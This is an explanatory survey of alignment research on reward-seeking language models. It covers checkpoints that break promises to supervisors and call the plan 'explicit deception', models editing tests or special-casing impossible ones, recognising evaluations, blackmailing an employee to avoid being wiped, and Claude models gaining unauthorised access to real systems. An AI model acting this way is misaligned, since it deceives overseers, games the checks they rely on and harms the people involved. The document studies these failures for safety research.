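To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They prompted the model to act for that authority in workspaces with many conflicting requests and kept the runs in which it did so. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs to present pleasing the authority as the model's own aim, and trained the model to imitate the edited runs.

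On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three versions of the model. For example, the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when the preferences were reversed. A method that always identified the grader would have failed on the other two versions.

Across three other sets of tasks, the method again identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing versions, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on all three. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the original model's preference for the grader, which training had to overcome. Their measurements support this explanation, because training moved the model towards users on every set of tasks, though not always far enough to reverse its preference. The method therefore seems better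 at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which authority the model ultimately follows. The check also relied on motives instilled by imitation, which may be shallower than those that emerge in reinforcement learning.

### What changed while o3 trained?

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run meant to make o3 more capable. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the o3 that OpenAI released would behave. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two versions of each conflict.

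On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other authorities, which were users, leadership and European law. For all three pairs, the estimated probability that this gap grew between the first and last checkpoints rounds to 100%. Preferences among the other three authorities changed comparatively little, although the gap between users and European law probably also grew (98% probability). The later checkpoints had therefore not simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

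The increase was clear on short Python problems but much less certain on a set of standard programming exercises, where the probability of an increase ranged from 60% to 81%. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the model's preference for the grader over users probably fell. Højmark and colleagues do not know why. These tasks may bring out less reward-seeking, or the model may be less likely to recall the documents while doing them. Either way, the checkpoints had no motive that showed equally in every programming task, let alone in every domain.

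### A promise that the grader may or may not reward

A further experiment used two versions of the documents, and in both the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagree about honesty. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and the leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

The model then had to complete a coding task that required a restricted file-editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The late checkpoint broke this promise in 87% of runs if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

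For the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise are 0.87/0.13, or about 6.69, in the first condition and 0.09/0.91, or about 0.099, in the second. The log-odds gap is therefore

Δ = ln(6.69) − ln(0.099) ≈ 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.21

With about 300 runs in each condition, adding the two imaginary runs would only reduce this to about 4.16. The table compares the checkpoints without that adjustment.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, grader rewards completion | Breaks promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap | Ratio of the odds |
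|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.21 | 68 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. When documents led it to believe that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the task finished. Reward-seeking can therefore produce good behaviour, but only while the model believes that good behaviour earns reward.

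In one run, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments and considered whether the task was a test of that rule. It decided that the grader would run unit tests, so an unfinished task would count as a failure. It then made the promise and broke it, describing its own plan as "explicit deception". The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late checkpoint in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in a regulatory report.

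### Why would a reward hacker care about quotation marks?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass unit tests by editing the tests. This made it possible to test whether learning one kind of hack makes a model more responsive to graders in general. The documents about programming style did not mention editing tests.

Before the hacking training, gpt-oss-120b used comprehensions 33 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them than when it preferred loops, averaged over conflicts with the other three authorities. Afterward, the difference was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b picked up hacking faster and reasoned about reward more openly. But the comparison between the two models is rough, because "OpenAI's leadership"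 may mean little to a model OpenAI didn't train.

This result fits the explanation that hacking spreads through a general motive to satisfy the grader, or through a persona defined by that motive, such as a student who will do anything for a good mark. Learning only to edit test files would not explain why a model changes how it builds lists. A generally dishonest persona would not explain it either, since a dishonest programmer has no more use for list comprehensions than an honest one.

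The hacking model's other behaviour also suggests that it learned something broader than one way of cheating. After training on the documents, the gpt-oss-120b hacker edited test files in only 2% of runs, no more than the original model did. But it passed a deliberately impossible test in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original, by writing special cases into its solutions.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had planted beliefs about reward in a similar way for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their documents described biases that reward models supposedly have. The model then behaved in ways those biases would reward, even for biases that it had never practised exploiting and knew only from the documents.

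This is similar to the case of the network that drafts a contract for an imagined grader, but Marks and colleagues deliberately gave their model such a hidden objective so that other researchers could try to find it. Their experiment shows that this kind of motive can extend to behaviour the model did not practise in training, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce the motive.

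### Could something other than reward-seeking explain the o3 results?

The late o3 checkpoint might only have been better at remembering the documents. On the ten sets of tasks that put code in an ethically awkward situation, it mentioned the planted preferences in 11% of the runs with the longest reasoning, up from about 1% at the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only runs in which the model correctly recalled a preference. The gap still appeared to grow, with a probability of at least 99.7% for every pair that included the grader. But this check kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on any of those ten sets, so the evidence is weaker than the probability suggests.

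Højmark and colleagues also still found the growth when they compared runs with reasoning of similar length, and when they measured it in percentage points instead of log-odds. When asked, the late checkpoint rated all the documents as slightly less realistic than the early checkpoint had, and it had not come to find the ones about graders more believable than the rest.

Another possibility is that a model that programs better pays more attention to anything that sounds like expert advice on code. One of the documents about the grader describes comprehensions as a sign of expertise, and a model that cared about good code for its own sake might follow that advice. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by giving the grader preferences that conflict with PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but have not done so. This objection applies less to the promise experiment, because breaking a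 promise does not make code better.

The method also has wider limits. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, not the long projects on which reward-seeking could do the most harm. All the evidence about change during ordinary training comes from one run of one model. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader's influence with that of only three other authorities, so something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might have more influence than any of these four.

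A negative result would be hard to interpret. Models often answered direct questions about the planted beliefs correctly but failed to use the beliefs in a task, as the language models in Lepori and colleagues' study failed to use a grid they had represented. For example, Kimi K2.5 almost never mentioned the planted preference about error handling during the promise task. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a researcher who found no effect in a new model could not tell whether the model was indifferent to reward or had not absorbed the belief. Future models might also recognise that someone had planted a belief and hide their response to it.

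Finally, training on the documents produces a new model, and the conclusions are supposed to apply to the original one. Some side effects of this training would probably cancel out, because both versions of each conflict use documents of the same length and structure. But Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models before and after training on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

### What do models represent when they don't mention the grader?

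Researchers can also use probes and interventions to look for a representation of the grader inside the network, as they did for the board in Othello-GPT.

According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, early versions of the model speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. A monitor that read the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. This is evidence that the model sometimes represents a grader without mentioning it, but it doesn't show that the model acted differently as a result.

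According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that linear probes showed Fable 5 represents training environments that are easy to hack differently from those that are hard to hack. This difference grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers changed the model's internal activity to suppress its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

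This means the model uses the representation to earn its reward, rather than just registering that it is being graded. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, predicted reward without using the prediction to choose their actions. But the finding doesn't establish the model's motive. A model that wanted to do the task well could also use its idea of the grader to work out what the task required, and would then do worse without it, as a student would in an exam after forgetting what the examiner asked for.

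Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the Fable 5 card, reports that in coding environments with a high risk of hacking, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of grading, and in 6% the model was actively exploiting it. The 5% for Opus 4.8 isn't directly comparable because it doesn't come from the same selection of risky environments. The blog also reports that the awareness changed how Fable 5 presented its work, but not the code itself. For example, the model added hedges and drew attention to its own transparency. Adjusting presentation to please a grader is a fairly mild form of approval-seeking, and a grader that reads only the code would miss it.

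Models may also represent whether they are being tested, which would let a reward-seeker behave differently in tests than in real use. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

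## Do good dispositions carry over as well?

Training a model to cheat at one task can make it cheat, flatter or lie at others. If networks store dispositions in a form that works across domains, honesty and care for the user should carry over too. A model asked to draft a contract might then include clauses that protect the client, even though no grader will read the document. How well honesty transfers also matters for the toy equations about reward-seeking, in which adding tasks favours reward-seeking only if it transfers better than honesty and other competing motives.

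### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in three fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns from a company's email that an employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair, and could blackmail him. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

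Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base networks behind them. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it. Both models are now several generations old.

Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time, averaged over the three dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always behaved well. This barely helped. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an extra instruction telling the assistant to think carefully about its role, act openly and respect established rules. Training on these responses, with the instruction removed, helped much more. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it spent more of each response explaining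 its ethical obligations.

In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much capacity an automated defence should be able to cut without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a number, explains why people should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions in the three dilemmas |
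|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice about users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two models look equally good on this test. But on a broader set of automated audits, the model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either amount of test-like data. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test can hide a problem without removing much of it.

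Comparing the second and third rows comes close to isolating the effect of reasons, because the dilemmas were alike and the assistant never took the harmful action. However, the extra instruction could also have changed the assistant's tone or its choice among acceptable actions. The advice dataset provides further evidence. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of harmful actions rose from 1% to 19%. So moving the dilemma from the model to the user achieved little by itself, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. But rewriting may have improved the assistant's judgement as well as its explanations.

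"Reasons" here means explanations in the assistant's visible answers. Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's private reasoning when they made these datasets.

The model learned from this advice by imitation, with no grader scoring its answers, so reward-seeking cannot explain why its own conduct improved. A change of persona can explain it, because someone who gives careful advice about other people's dilemmas probably would not blackmail a colleague. The mechanism that seems to spread bad behaviour may therefore spread good behaviour too.

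### Documents about a character

In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which also fits the persona explanation. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave.

They therefore tried to change those expectations. Before teaching a base model to chat, they trained it on artificial documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories did not target blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large mixture of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, although that training also rewarded harmless behaviour.

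The model did not fully adopt the character. It gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer cleaner evidence that such documents affect what a model learns from examples. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of good behaviour, then trained them all on the same examples. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values, so the documents must have influenced how the models generalised from the examples.

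OpenAI had less success. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned ones. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't show which of these differences mattered.

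### How varied does the training have to be?

Kutasov and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly, using reinforcement learning. Their basic environments contained harmful requests in ordinary conversations. They kept the requests but added more complex instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. With these additions, the model improved slightly but noticeably faster on the three dilemmas. A wider range of harmful topics can't explain this, because the requests were the same. However, the test dilemmas also involve tools, so the additions made training more like the test as well as more varied.

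The effects of narrow training sometimes spread. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on several public tests. Their best methods also reduced the failure on a test they had not used and in longer audited conversations, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. A developer who measures a failure in several ways may therefore find a fix that works beyond those measurements. However, carrying over from one test of deception to another is a smaller step than carrying over from the advice a model gives to the actions it takes.

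Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of relying on one kind of test. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from this training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda adds that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests partly because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it has learned something closer to pleasing a grader than to being honest.

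Anthropic's researchers have since become more guarded about generalisation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is an overall judgement, not an experiment, but it applies to much newer models than Sonnet 4. It is compatible with the earlier results because Kutasov and colleagues were describing the most successful of many methods they tried.

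### When later training rewards the opposite

Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in environments that reward hacking. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether similar methods would. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, which made them good markers of the constitution's influence.

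In character training, the model learned first from documents about its constitution, then from examples of answers that followed it, and finally from reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether it followed the rules. The trained model chose the right cheese and the American company almost every time. It also gamed fewer of the small, mostly written tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*.

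The good behaviour carried over unevenly even before any opposing training. In a related set of dilemmas where a model could blackmail someone, leak confidential documents or let a person die, two of the three character-trained models took harmful actions more often than the original, in 9.6% and 6.5% of samples compared with 2.4%. In one case, a model forwarded a company's confidential documents to an outsider because its instructions told it to serve Chinese interests. Its training had taught it to favour America, so it seems to have learned to follow whatever rule it was given.

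Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for breaking their rules. In one experiment, the models could earn a high score in programming environments by cheating. On programming tasks with impossible tests, the original model's cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat.

More programming practice alone might have weakened the models' adherence to their rules. As a control, Khursheed and colleagues trained two character-trained models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, restoring the tests before grading so that a model could not pass by editing them. One model's constitution said its rules applied because they were assigned, while the other's derived them from loyalty to America.

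| Constitution | Cheating after ordinary coding | Cheating after hackable coding | Lying before | Lying after ordinary coding | Lying after hackable coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Loyalty to America | 6.4% | 13% | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

The lying rates come from a test that pressures a model to contradict facts it knows. The control shows that most of the cheating happened because it was rewarded. Lying also rose after ordinary coding training, so rewarded cheating cannot be the only cause. The gap between 52% and 13% is less informative than it looks, because repeated runs with the same constitution also varied widely and the control had only one run per model.

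Some of the models' training survived. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly remained, while the preference for America often weakened, even after ordinary coding. On the written tasks, the character-trained models still gamed the scoring about half as often as the original model did after the same hackable training. They had learned a rule against gaming any evaluation, and it still partly held in writing after it had failed in programming. If one general disposition had controlled both kinds of behaviour, rewarding cheating in code should have weakened it in both.

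Khursheed and colleagues also tried to protect the rules by mixing constitution questions into the hackable training. These made up about a quarter of the tokens, and some were about not gaming a metric. A comparison run used ordinary chat requests instead. The models gamed the written tasks 24% to 26% of the time with constitution questions and 37% with chat, but the constitution questions did not reduce cheating in programming. Both runs included the same amount of extra conversation, so the difference on written tasks comes from rewarding the models for following the constitution. That reward protected good behaviour in settings similar to the questions, but not in code.

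These results fit earlier reports of good behaviour surviving later training. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which training against scheming lost only a little of its effect when further reinforcement learning, which did not reward scheming, improved the model's abilities. Together with the ordinary-coding control, this suggests that what later training rewards matters more than its amount.

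### Keeping the rule and explaining it away

In the second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems. They rewarded models for answering the rewritten requests and penalised them for answering the plain versions. After 60 steps of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in mathematical form, and the character-trained models did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the difference had almost disappeared. Character training caused a similar delay even when the constitution had no rule against harm.

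The character-trained models retained their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers, their written reasoning included arguments that the rules did not apply. One model described a shiv, an improvised blade, as "just a small weapon". The original model produced such arguments before only 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Putting the constitution back in the prompt reduced harmful answers but did not undo most of the training's effect.

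Anthropic reported something similar after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model can therefore think about a principle in a new domain without acting on it, much as a network can represent a chessboard without using that representation to choose a move.

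Khursheed and colleagues also compared three constitutions that contained the same rules. One gave no reason for the rules, one said that they applied because they were assigned, and one derived them from American interests. The models trained on the three constitutions were about equally harmful after the second experiment and explained their rules away about equally often. This appears to conflict with the Anthropic experiments, in which reasons were important. Khursheed and colleagues also report that Li, Wichers and colleagues found a different result, in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules.

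The studies varied different things. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples that reasoned about ethics with examples that mostly just behaved well. Khursheed and colleagues trained all their models on answers produced by reasoning about the constitution, and varied only the ultimate justification. That justification was also strange, since it presented honesty as a way for Americans to outcompete foreigners. Their comparison used one small model, with one character-training run for each constitution, so it shows only that adding a reason to a rule is not always enough.

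### A grader as the trigger

Khursheed and colleagues also tested how closely misconduct can stay tied to a trigger when it is rewarded only after that trigger. They used the original gpt-oss-20b, without character training, and placed a paragraph before some harmful requests. In it, the user claimed to be John, a grader in the model's training who gave low scores for cautious or partial answers. The model earned reward for answering harmful requests that followed this paragraph and lost reward for answering the others.

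Before training, the model gave no harmful answers with or without the paragraph. By the end, it gave harmful answers to 96% of new requests with the paragraph and fewer than 1% without it. In its reasoning before 94% of the harmful answers, it treated the grader's preference as a reason to answer. It also gave harmful answers when the paragraph was paraphrased without the trigger words, and did so less often when the user denied being a grader. The model seems to have responded to the paragraph's meaning as well as its wording.

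This is a clear case of reinforcement learning producing behaviour that the model justifies by citing a grader's preferences. But Khursheed and colleagues stated those preferences in the prompt and rewarded answering only when the prompt included them, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would look for a grader elsewhere.

Midway through training, the misconduct spread beyond its trigger, and the model answered up to a third of harmful requests even without the paragraph. This share fell as training continued to penalise such answers. The penalty probably caused the fall, but there was only one run, and a matching run without the penalty would be needed to measure how far the habit spreads on its own.
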